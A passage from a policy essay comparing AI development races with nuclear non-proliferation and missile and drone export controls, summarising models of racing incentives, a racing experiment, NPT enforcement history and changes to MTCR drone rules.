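Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle for delay. Under a rule that slows every developer equally, the hurdle is only r. All the hazard then counts in favour of waiting, and no developer's odds of winning the prize change.

Both parts of the racing hurdle rise with the number of developers, N, because each developer's delay then removes a smaller share of the total hazard and each has more rivals to win customers from. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and Π at three times B. With that κ, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

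| Developers | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Four developers would go even faster if the model did not reserve 5% of computing power for safety research. The gap between the common rule and two racing developers is far wider than the gap between two racing developers and four. On these figures, getting developers to slow down together would help much more than keeping their number small.

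### If every developer brings its own hazard

In the table, four developers produce no more total hazard than two if they all work at the same pace. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect of incentives. But a new developer may well be a new source of accidents, as in the illustration with 3, 10 and 20 developers, and Gan also considers a version in which each developer carries a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the total for three. The hurdle becomes

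V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB).

This gives 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Each developer now counts the same part of the hazard however many rivals it has. With more than three developers, each one's expected winnings, Π/N, become small compared with the business it would keep without winning, so it has slightly less reason to hurry.

Total risk still rises with each added developer in the cases Gan calculated, from one to five developers, because the slower pace does not make up for the extra sources of hazard. Gan presents this as a numerical result, not a theorem, so different values could produce a different pattern.

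### Restraint by one developer

Gan's model also estimates how much a single developer can achieve by slowing down. If one of three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments. In their model, a firm that convincingly promises to move cautiously gives its rivals a reason to slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. The number of developers may decide which picture is closer to the truth. When developers start level in Gan's model, a small act of restraint by one leads the others to slow down only if

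Π/B > N(N − 2).

Two developers always meet this condition. Three meet it if the prize is worth more than 3 times the business each would keep anyway, four if it is worth more than 8 times, and five if it is worth more than 15 times. If the prize is below the relevant threshold, the others speed up. One developer's restraint improves the others' odds of winning. A developer that was already likely to win has less to gain from extra speed, but one with many rivals may now have a good enough chance to justify speeding up.

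Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, and concludes that it would not slow the race. The accord does not limit research, so every developer faces the same hurdle as before. It could still lower the risk if audits led developers to do more safety work. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, even though developers respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. Adding a common rule on research at the 25% safety share would lower the probability to 4.1%. These figures do not measure how well the accord's audits would work.

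### Why complete publication would end the race

Gan's most surprising result covers the case where every developer immediately publishes all its findings about capability, so that all of them always work from the same frontier. Nobody can gain a head start, so the prize term disappears from the hurdle. Each developer's research now brings forward everyone's arrival and raises the whole industry's hazard in the same proportion. Each developer therefore weighs all the hazard from its research against the loss from delay, and its hurdle falls to r. Developers would choose the same pace as under the common rule without having to agree on one, however many of them there were.

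Real releases fall short of this ideal. A developer that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, which restores part of the contest. Developers also keep some research private, which restores the reward for speed. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can use published findings too.

The catastrophe in the model is a failure or loss of control at one of the developers. The model does not include people who might use published findings to cause harm. Its result therefore concerns only the incentives of a closed group of developers and does not show whether publishing a dangerous capability would be wise.

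### How far the percentages rest on judgement

Gan describes the figures as an illustrative scenario. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% probability of catastrophe are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50% research share for three developers and chose the value of κ that produces it, so the shares for two and four developers depend on that assumption.

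The results are sensitive to these inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the probability at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes three developers choose a 50% share, because the ordinary wish for earlier income is enough to make them go faster. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give a median risk of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not limited to a takeoff at full speed, so they are probably lower than the figure the model needs, but they show how contestable 75% is.

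An even more important assumption in the baseline is that safety research makes steady progress, which is why waiting has a benefit. Without that progress, each month of delay would only prolong the exposure to danger. A racing developer would not slow down, and a common rule would not require it to, however many developers there were.

The result for the hurdle is more robust, because when developers share a given total hazard, the hurdle rises with N for any positive values of r, κ, Π and B. Whether a higher hurdle also means faster development depends on how V changes with speed, and in some of Gan's variations V stops rising before developers reach their maximum pace.

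### Two firms that can respond to each other

In Gan's model, developers choose one pace and keep to it, whereas *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and can see what the other has done. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, but only while the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

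Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at top speed with "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. If both firms race, their profits grow (1 − g)(α − β) faster than under pacing. When the hazard of racing is lower than this, both prefer to race, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing. If one firm races and its rival's conduct doesn't change, its profit grows (1 − g)α faster. When the hazard is higher than this, a firm does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never will, so firms will not keep racing unconditionally, and they can sustain pacing. Between these two cutoffs, either outcome is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

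In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard is 0.9 and one firm starts slightly ahead. Against a rival that will always race, the leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396 if it waits for the rival to catch up before racing. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off pacing if each could count on the other to do the same.

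In the restrained outcome, the firm that is behind still races. The leader slows down until the follower catches up, and the two then advance together at the pace of safety knowledge. If the frontier is already far ahead of safety knowledge, the leader does not wait. As capability spreads, a newcomer would normally start behind, so it would be the one racing. In the model this does no harm, because only the more advanced firm's capability creates danger, but the leader has to accept losing its advantage.

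Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm develops a model and when it releases the model publicly, and assume that the rival learns of the model only on release. During the lag, a firm can race unnoticed and build a lead that it will keep even after the rival responds. Under their formula, with a constant hazard, the values above and a discount rate of 3, the longest lag pacing can survive is 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 when it is 0.6. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag because it no longer depends on the fear of retaliation. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the firms could in effect shorten the lag.

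This seems to contradict the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. But those teams choose a safety level once and cannot revise it, so learning that a rival is close can only add to the pressure to choose a lower one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can act on what it learns, so a rival that expects to be found out has less reason to break away. Openness is more likely to support a safety norm if developers learn of a breach while they can still respond.

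This model has only two firms. When pacing depends on the threat of a renewed race, adding a third firm would bring back Oye's problem of how to punish only the defector. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a firm holds back to protect its own profits, and that motive is more likely than the threat to remain effective as firms are added.

### A laboratory race between pairs

Evidence on how people behave in such a race is scarce. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people for an online experiment, and 340 finished it. Each played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more in each round. If the other player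 chose safe development, a player earned 2.4 units for choosing unsafe and 1 for choosing safe. If the other player chose unsafe development, those amounts were 2 and 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 units, and tied players split them.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen it in half the rounds therefore had a 45% chance of losing those earnings.

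Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would influence their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players in the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe more often than either of the other groups.

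The main findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.3 times as high if the other player had just chosen it. Players may be copying a rival's risk-taking, but pairs may also differ in ways that affect both players. The association is weaker in the statistical model planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, and is just short of significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057).

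The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. When a player and their rival had both just chosen safe, the player was more likely to switch to unsafe the further behind they were. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the pattern reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again.

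Even a firm result from pairs would not show what happens with more players. Suppose each rival has an independent 10% chance of choosing unsafe each round. A player with one rival sees an unsafe choice in 10% of rounds, while a player with nine rivals sees at least one in 61%. If people choose unsafe after seeing any rival do so, a larger group would fall into unsafe play much sooner. If they follow the majority, a larger group might be more stable than a pair. The experiment also made unsafe development risky only for the player who chose it, so it could not measure whether people become more careless about harming others as the group grows. A version with groups of different sizes and a shared risk of disaster could test both effects.

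## The nuclear non-proliferation regime as nuclear technology spread

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have lasted about eighty years, during which many more states became able to build them. The main agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Nearly every state has joined. Among the states that have nuclear weapons, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

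### A bargain between unequal parties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) treats the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to inspections. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to pursue disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* recounts that many of the states without nuclear weapons called these terms unfair, including Argentina, which described the treaty as "the disarmament of the disarmed".

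Access to technology gives members something to lose if they break the rules, but it also brings them closer to a weapon. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel usually contains 3% to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. A state that has enriched uranium to 4.5% for fuel has done about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, by the standard measure of enrichment effort.

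### How safeguards detect diversion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares its stocks, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. A shortfall the state cannot explain may be a sign of diversion.

The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A state could turn such material into a weapon within weeks, so the agency aims to check fresh stocks of it every month. It checks low-enriched uranium about once a year. Inspectors cannot stop a state from taking its own uranium, but early warning gives other governments time to respond.

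At first, inspectors concentrated on declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq, a treaty member, had run an enrichment programme at undeclared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Some states have refused it, partly because they fear that inspections reveal too much.

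According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. That record excludes states that never joined, and the treaty should not be credited with stopping Iraq, whose programme ended because of a war.

### India's test and the suppliers' response

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor Canada had supplied. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had not violated it, although Canada accused India of breaking a promise to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but most other governments did little.

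India's 1974 nuclear test showed that exports for civilian use could help a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty build a bomb. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 to agree on conditions for nuclear exports, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part although it did not join the treaty until 1992, so the group could restrain a supplier that the treaty did not bind. The group's controls made a weapons programme slower and more expensive, which reduced the gain from starting one.

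### Private suppliers and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained designs for enrichment centrifuges while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. A centrifuge plant is smaller and uses far less electricity than the gaseous diffusion plants of the early nuclear powers, so it is easier to hide. Khan bought parts from European companies for Pakistan's programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. One of its suppliers was a factory in Malaysia, a country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

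Khan's network made it easier for a buyer to start a secret programme, but each additional middleman and shipment increased the chance of discovery. American and British intelligence agencies penetrated the network, and in 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan's punishment was comparatively light. He confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him, although he then spent five years under house arrest.

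### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. When the IAEA began inspections in 1992, samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but other governments could not agree on a penalty severe enough to change its course. North Korea threatened to leave the treaty, froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, and announced its withdrawal in 2003. It conducted its first nuclear test in 2006, and the United Nations (UN) Security Council then imposed sanctions.

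The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A state can therefore acquire technology as a member and leave before building a weapon. If many states expected to do this, membership would reveal little about their intentions.

One state's violation can also affect whether other states comply. Kaplow (2014) analyzed data on violations of the non-proliferation regime and found strong support for the claim that the regime's track record influences compliance. This resembles the opening illustration of 20 developers, where one breach led to others.

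### The exemption for India

From 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group generally required buyers that were not recognised nuclear-weapon states to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. In September 2008, after pressure from the United States, the group exempted India. India agreed to open its civilian facilities to inspectors and continue its moratorium on testing, but it kept its weapons and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

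The exemption extended inspections to more of India's reactors, which improved detection. It also ended much of the penalty for India's 1974 nuclear test and gave the country access to foreign fuel and reactors that other states could get only by renouncing weapons. China later supplied additional reactors to Pakistan, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them. Partly admitting a state that will not disarm anyway can be sensible, but it makes staying outside the regime more attractive to other states willing to wait.

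### A regime enforced by two rivals

The 1974 test and the Khan network raise the question of who will take on the burden of stopping a state determined to build nuclear weapons. Scholars had explained the NPT either as a grand bargain, which most states join because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel that the strongest states impose on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two accounts, arguing that the superpowers had to coerce a few states into compliance and could do so only because most states complied voluntarily.

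For example, suppose that preventing proliferation is worth 30 units to each of two superpowers, and that coercing one state determined to build weapons takes resources worth 10 units. If the superpowers split the burden equally, they can justify coercing up to six states, while one acting alone can justify only three. If 20 states were determined to build weapons, coercing them all would take 200 units, more than three times the 60 that prevention is worth to both superpowers together.

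The superpowers also needed to collude because each feared that the other would exploit its restraint. If the United States had pressed its allies to give up nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union helped its own allies get them, American restraint would have achieved little. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' change of policy to their experience with France and China, whose nuclear programmes made them more independent allies. They find support for their theory in the treaty negotiations and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

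Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article for *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), doubts that troublesome allies were the main cause. He gives more weight to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which made both governments eager to stabilise their rivalry, and to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany. If Nuti is right, rivals may cooperate to limit proliferation mainly when they need calmer relations for other reasons.

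Coe and Vaynman's explanation implies that the regime becomes harder to enforce as more states can supply nuclear technology. In the illustration, if targets can turn to a new supplier and coercing each one takes 20 units of resources instead of 10, the two superpowers can coerce only three states instead of six. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, reaches a similar conclusion by studying suppliers, buyers and the states that try to thwart their deals. Without a cartel to regulate transfers, more suppliers enter the market and compete, which makes it easier for buyers to obtain weapons. A new supplier does not necessarily weaken enforcement if it joins the cartel, as the Soviet Union's part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group showed.

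Enforcement was never uniform, even while the superpowers cooperated. The same review forum discusses research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller on Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. When the United States failed to stop these countries' nuclear programmes, it pressed their governments to hide their capability and not to test, which limited the open challenge to the non-proliferation norm. The United States also sometimes put other goals first. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, acknowledged the objection to Pakistan's programme but said that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

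### Did membership reduce weapons programmes?

A simple comparison of treaty members with non-members is misleading, because states with no interest in nuclear weapons are the most willing to join. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no such interest and all of them join. The other 20 are interested, and half of them start a weapons programme whether or not they join the treaty. If four of the interested states join, the 84 members will have two programmes and the 16 non-members will have eight. The rate is 2.4% among members and 50% among non-members, although the treaty has had no effect.

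Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate its general willingness to accept treaty obligations, and controlled for it when comparing NPT members with non-members. Membership was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons. They suggest the treaty might have this effect because inspections and other exchanges of information make cheating riskier, and because membership can change a country's domestic politics.

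Their correction works only to the extent that a state's record on other treaties indicates its attitude to nuclear weapons. A government that readily signs agreements on trade or the environment may still want a bomb because it has a dangerous neighbour. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether statistics can settle the question, and notes that 13 quantitative studies produced varied results. Comparison is also difficult because nearly every state has joined the treaty, leaving few non-members.

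If Coe and Vaynman are right, comparing members with non-members may understate the regime's effect. The superpowers also put pressure on states that had not joined, so some of those states may have abandoned programmes because of the regime. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, whereas earlier studies had found otherwise.

### Why there are nine nuclear states

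In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists nine today, the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six weapons but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Kennedy was warning of what might happen if efforts to prevent proliferation failed, so the lower number does not show that he overestimated the danger.

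Technical difficulty explains part of the gap. Plants for producing fissile material accounted for more than 80% of the cost of the Manhattan Project. But Japan and Germany have long had the skills and industry to build nuclear weapons and have not done so, while North Korea built them despite being poor. Chicago Policy Review's *Advancing the Study of Nuclear (Non)proliferation* (2017) discusses research suggesting that less foreign assistance might make nuclear development more expensive without much reducing the risk of proliferation.

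Alliances help to explain why several rich states did not build nuclear weapons. American protection reduced the need for West Germany, Japan and South Korea to have their own. That protection also gave the United States leverage, and in the 1970s American officials pressed South Korea to drop a weapons programme. Hal Brands, another contributor to the review forum edited by Maddux, asks how much of this restraint came from the promise of protection and how much from the American troops stationed there.

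The difficulty of building nuclear weapons and the protection of alliances could not easily have replaced the regime. A country protected by an ally still wants to know whether its neighbours are building bombs, and inspections help it find out. Technical difficulty makes those inspections possible, because producing fissile material takes time and specialised equipment. The regime probably reduced the number of nuclear states, but nobody can separate its effect from that of alliances with much confidence, since the United States used both to limit proliferation.

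### Waltz and Sagan on whether more may be better

All these explanations treat fewer nuclear states as a success. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist scholar, disagreed in a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*. He argued that nuclear-armed states behave cautiously because the weapons make it obvious how destructive a major war would be, and that even a small arsenal can deter an attack if enough of it would survive a first strike to retaliate. He favoured a gradual spread over a rapid one, to give new nuclear states and their rivals time to adjust. In 2012 he argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would make the Middle East more stable by balancing Israel.

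Scott Sagan replied to Kenneth Waltz in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), that military organisations, not perfectly rational states, control the weapons. Officers may favour a preventive war while a rival is still weak, and new nuclear states may lack civilian leaders strong enough to overrule them. Military routines can also cause accidents or leave weapons exposed to a first strike. Sagan had already documented close calls in the American arsenal, despite the country's wealth and long experience with nuclear weapons.

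If Waltz is right, breaking the non-proliferation norm may do others little harm or even benefit them, and punishing a state for acquiring nuclear weapons could make everyone less safe. In the review forum, Julia Macdonald asks why the superpowers worked so hard to prevent the spread of these weapons if they make states cautious. Mark Bell's research on Britain, which the forum also reviews, suggests that acquiring them can make various kinds of behaviour easier, from compromise to aggression.

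India and Pakistan provided evidence for both sides. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and a year later they fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Sagan could point out that the weapons had not prevented a war, and Waltz could point out that it stayed limited. But Waltz's case depends on weapons that can survive an attack, which a state still building its first bomb does not have.

### Iran and the erosion of collusion

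Bas and Coe model this period of vulnerability. In their model, one state works on a weapon while a rival observes its progress imperfectly. Without a deal, the rival waits to attack until a weapon seems imminent. It may be wrong about the danger, or it may wait too long and discover that the other state already has a bomb.

In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran, a member of the NPT, in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites. They attacked Iran again in February 2026. The strikes damaged the programme but also left inspectors with much less information. Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that the IAEA has been unable to verify a stockpile of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. The stockpile would contain about ten times the 25 kg of uranium-235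 that the agency assumes is needed for a first bomb, and it has already had about 99% of the enrichment work that weapons-grade uranium requires. The agency also does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan.

In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that the United States, France, Germany and Britain demanded in November that Iran restore cooperation immediately. But Russia and China joined Iran in saying that full inspections depended on an end to attacks and threats. Both can veto Security Council resolutions, so Iran can expect them to block penalties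 the Western powers propose.

The attacks have also changed the argument inside Iran. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that a hardline faction called for withdrawal in October and cited the recent wars as proof that Iran needs a nuclear deterrent. Khatiri writes for an advocacy group critical of the Iranian government, but The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet, also reports that Iran's Assembly of Experts urged the leadership on 12 November to consider leaving. Earlier that month, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi had said that Iran remained a member and would uphold its commitments.

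Iran was also the main obstacle at the NPT's 2026 Review Conference, where members failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected to the removal of language condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called the failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the narrower lesson that review conferences should not focus on regional issues. The treaty remains in force without a final document, and its members expressed general support for it throughout the conference.

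The disarmament side of the bargain is also weaker. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Geo News reports that by May the draft conference document no longer directly called for the two countries to negotiate a successor. Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns of a three-way arms race among the United States, Russia and China that would undermine non-proliferation. In 2017, Macdonald had asked of Coe and Vaynman's theory whether a rising China would share the Soviet Union's interest in collusion.

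### How far the comparison with AI holds

Training a frontier AI model resembles enriching uranium in some ways. It takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and data centres whose buildings and electricity use are hard to hide. Export controls and inspections could therefore delay new developers or help detect them. Some proposals for AI governance also follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty in offering access to technology in return for restraint.

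The nuclear comparison is much weaker once a model exists. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a state that gives some away has less left, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights at almost no cost and still have the original. The closest nuclear equivalent is the centrifuge design that Khan took from the Netherlands, but anyone with a copied design still had to build a plant and enrich uranium for years. Someone with copied weights needs only enough hardware to run the model.

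Inspectors can also measure how enriched uranium is, which helps them distinguish civilian use from military use. A reactor that runs on uranium enriched to 4.5% does not need uranium enriched to 90%, so inspectors have reason to question a stock of it. The same AI model, with unchanged weights, can help one customer design a vaccine and another plan an attack, so it is harder to say what an inspector should look for.

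Commercial pressure also differs between the nuclear and AI industries. Nuclear suppliers sell expensive equipment to a small number of governments and power companies, and nobody can lawfully sell a nuclear weapon. AI developers sell general-purpose models to millions of customers. A developer that restricts its sales or releases can therefore lose much of its business, and any rival that refuses to join can take those customers.

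## Missile and drone export controls after new suppliers appeared

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of governments that supply missile technology, much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China, which became a major exporter of armed drones, has never belonged to it. The regime grew out of talks that began in 1983 among France, West Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States. Canada and Japan later joined, and the seven governments announced the regime in April 1987. It now has 35 members. It originally aimed to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and its members later extended it to missiles that could carry chemical and biological weapons.

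### A club without inspectors or penalties

MTCR members share a list of sensitive equipment and technology, and each controls exports through its own laws. Category I, the stricter part of the list, includes rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 km. It also includes their major parts, such as engines and guidance sets. The MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* set "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, whatever their purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), members may make exceptions on "rare occasions", but may not export factories that make Category I items. They have more discretion over Category II, which includes less sensitive parts and systems that fly as far with a smaller payload.

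Each government in the club makes its own export licensing decisions, without a vote by the other members, as MTCR (2017) explains in its handbook. Any change to the shared rules requires consensus. Members tell one another when they refuse an export so that the buyer cannot take the same order to another member, but this does not stop the buyer from going to a supplier outside the club.

The regime has no inspectors, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017) describes its guidelines as an informal standard, not a treaty. American law provides for sanctions on foreign companies that trade in missile technology, but these fall mainly on companies from non-member countries, so members risked little punishment for selling. They held back largely because they did not want missiles to spread and expected other members to hold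 back too.

### Why large drones counted as missiles

The regime covers every means of delivering these weapons except manned aircraft. A fighter jet that can drop a nuclear bomb is exempt, while a pilotless aircraft with the same payload falls into Category I. This distinction made more sense in 1987, when most drones were one-way targets for missile tests or made very short surveillance flights. Modern drones can fly for hours or days and then return to base. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, carries about 1,700 kg, which puts it in Category I, although it is slow and much easier to shoot down than a fighter.

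The 500 kg threshold also meant that the rules restrained sales of the largest armed drones without stopping the trade in smaller ones. Turkey has belonged to the MTCR since 1997, but its Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so Turkey could export it without facing the presumption of denial. China says that its export models fall just below Category I. Drones of this size can still destroy tanks and buildings.

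### From refused sales to new suppliers

Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones only to France. The United States refused requests from Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and all four then bought Chinese drones.

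China was outside the Missile Technology Control Regime partly because the members had rejected its application in 2004. It had agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, but suspicion over past violations contributed to the rejection, according to the Lowy Institute's *Global proliferation Chinese drones*. China also demanded less of its drone buyers than the United States did. The United States required buyers to obey international humanitarian law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people, and it could cut off spare parts if they broke those terms.

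American refusals also helped create a competitor inside the club. Turkey started its own drone industry after it could not import American models, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, shows that Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier of military drones by 2021. The table shows the dataset's figures for armed drones up to September 2023. The totals in the middle column come from JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*, and the last column converts CNAS's percentages into approximate numbers.

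| Supplier | Armed-drone transfers, 1995–2023 | Sales since 2018 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47 | 45 |
| China | 34 | 18 |
| United States | 12 | 6 |

By March 2025, 48 states operated armed medium-altitude drones that can fly for many hours, and 23 of them had first acquired such drones from Turkey, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the United States and Iran now account for 86% of military drone exports. That figure reflects the war in Ukraine, so it is a poor guide to the earlier market, in which many governments were looking for their first armed drone.

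China's entry into the armed drone market changed which countries had these drones as well as how many. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, analysed their spread from 1994 to 2019 and found that a country's type of government made a difference only after China entered the market. ThePrint reports that from then on, non-democracies were over four times more likely than democracies to pursue armed drones. They were more than eight times as likely to acquire them between 2011 and 2019, and nine of China's 11 customers were non-democracies.

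### The American reinterpretations

The United States first tried to change the rules by agreement. In March 2018 it proposed that members treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II, leaving cruise missiles and faster drones under the strict rule. American diplomats spent more than two years arguing for the proposal and revised it several times. But any of the other 34 members could block it, and Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, blamed "foot-dragging by some" for its failure.

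In July 2020 the United States adopted the speed limit on its own. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, denied that this broke the guidelines. He argued that a presumption can be overcome, just as evidence of guilt can overcome the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. He thought members had mistaken the strong presumption for a ban, and that this shut them out of a growing market for aircraft that posed little nuclear threat and left it to the least responsible suppliers. The new policy kept case-by-case review and the ban on exporting factories.

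The Biden administration kept the policy, and the second Trump administration loosened it further in September 2025. The State Department announced it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter jets, which the MTCR does not cover. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an official's hope that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s that Saudi Arabia had requested. Ford had argued at length that looser rules would help non-proliferation. In 2025 officials put more weight on competitiveness and faster sales, although the State Department said its reviews would still consider proliferation.

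The United States announced its new interpretation of the guidelines and claimed to be following them, so its conduct does not closely match either of Krasner's examples, the secret spies or the open seizure of diplomats. Other members could not easily call it a breach, because the guidelines leave each export decision to the exporting government, but they could cite the same interpretation to justify their own sales.

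### Did outside suppliers replace the refused sales?

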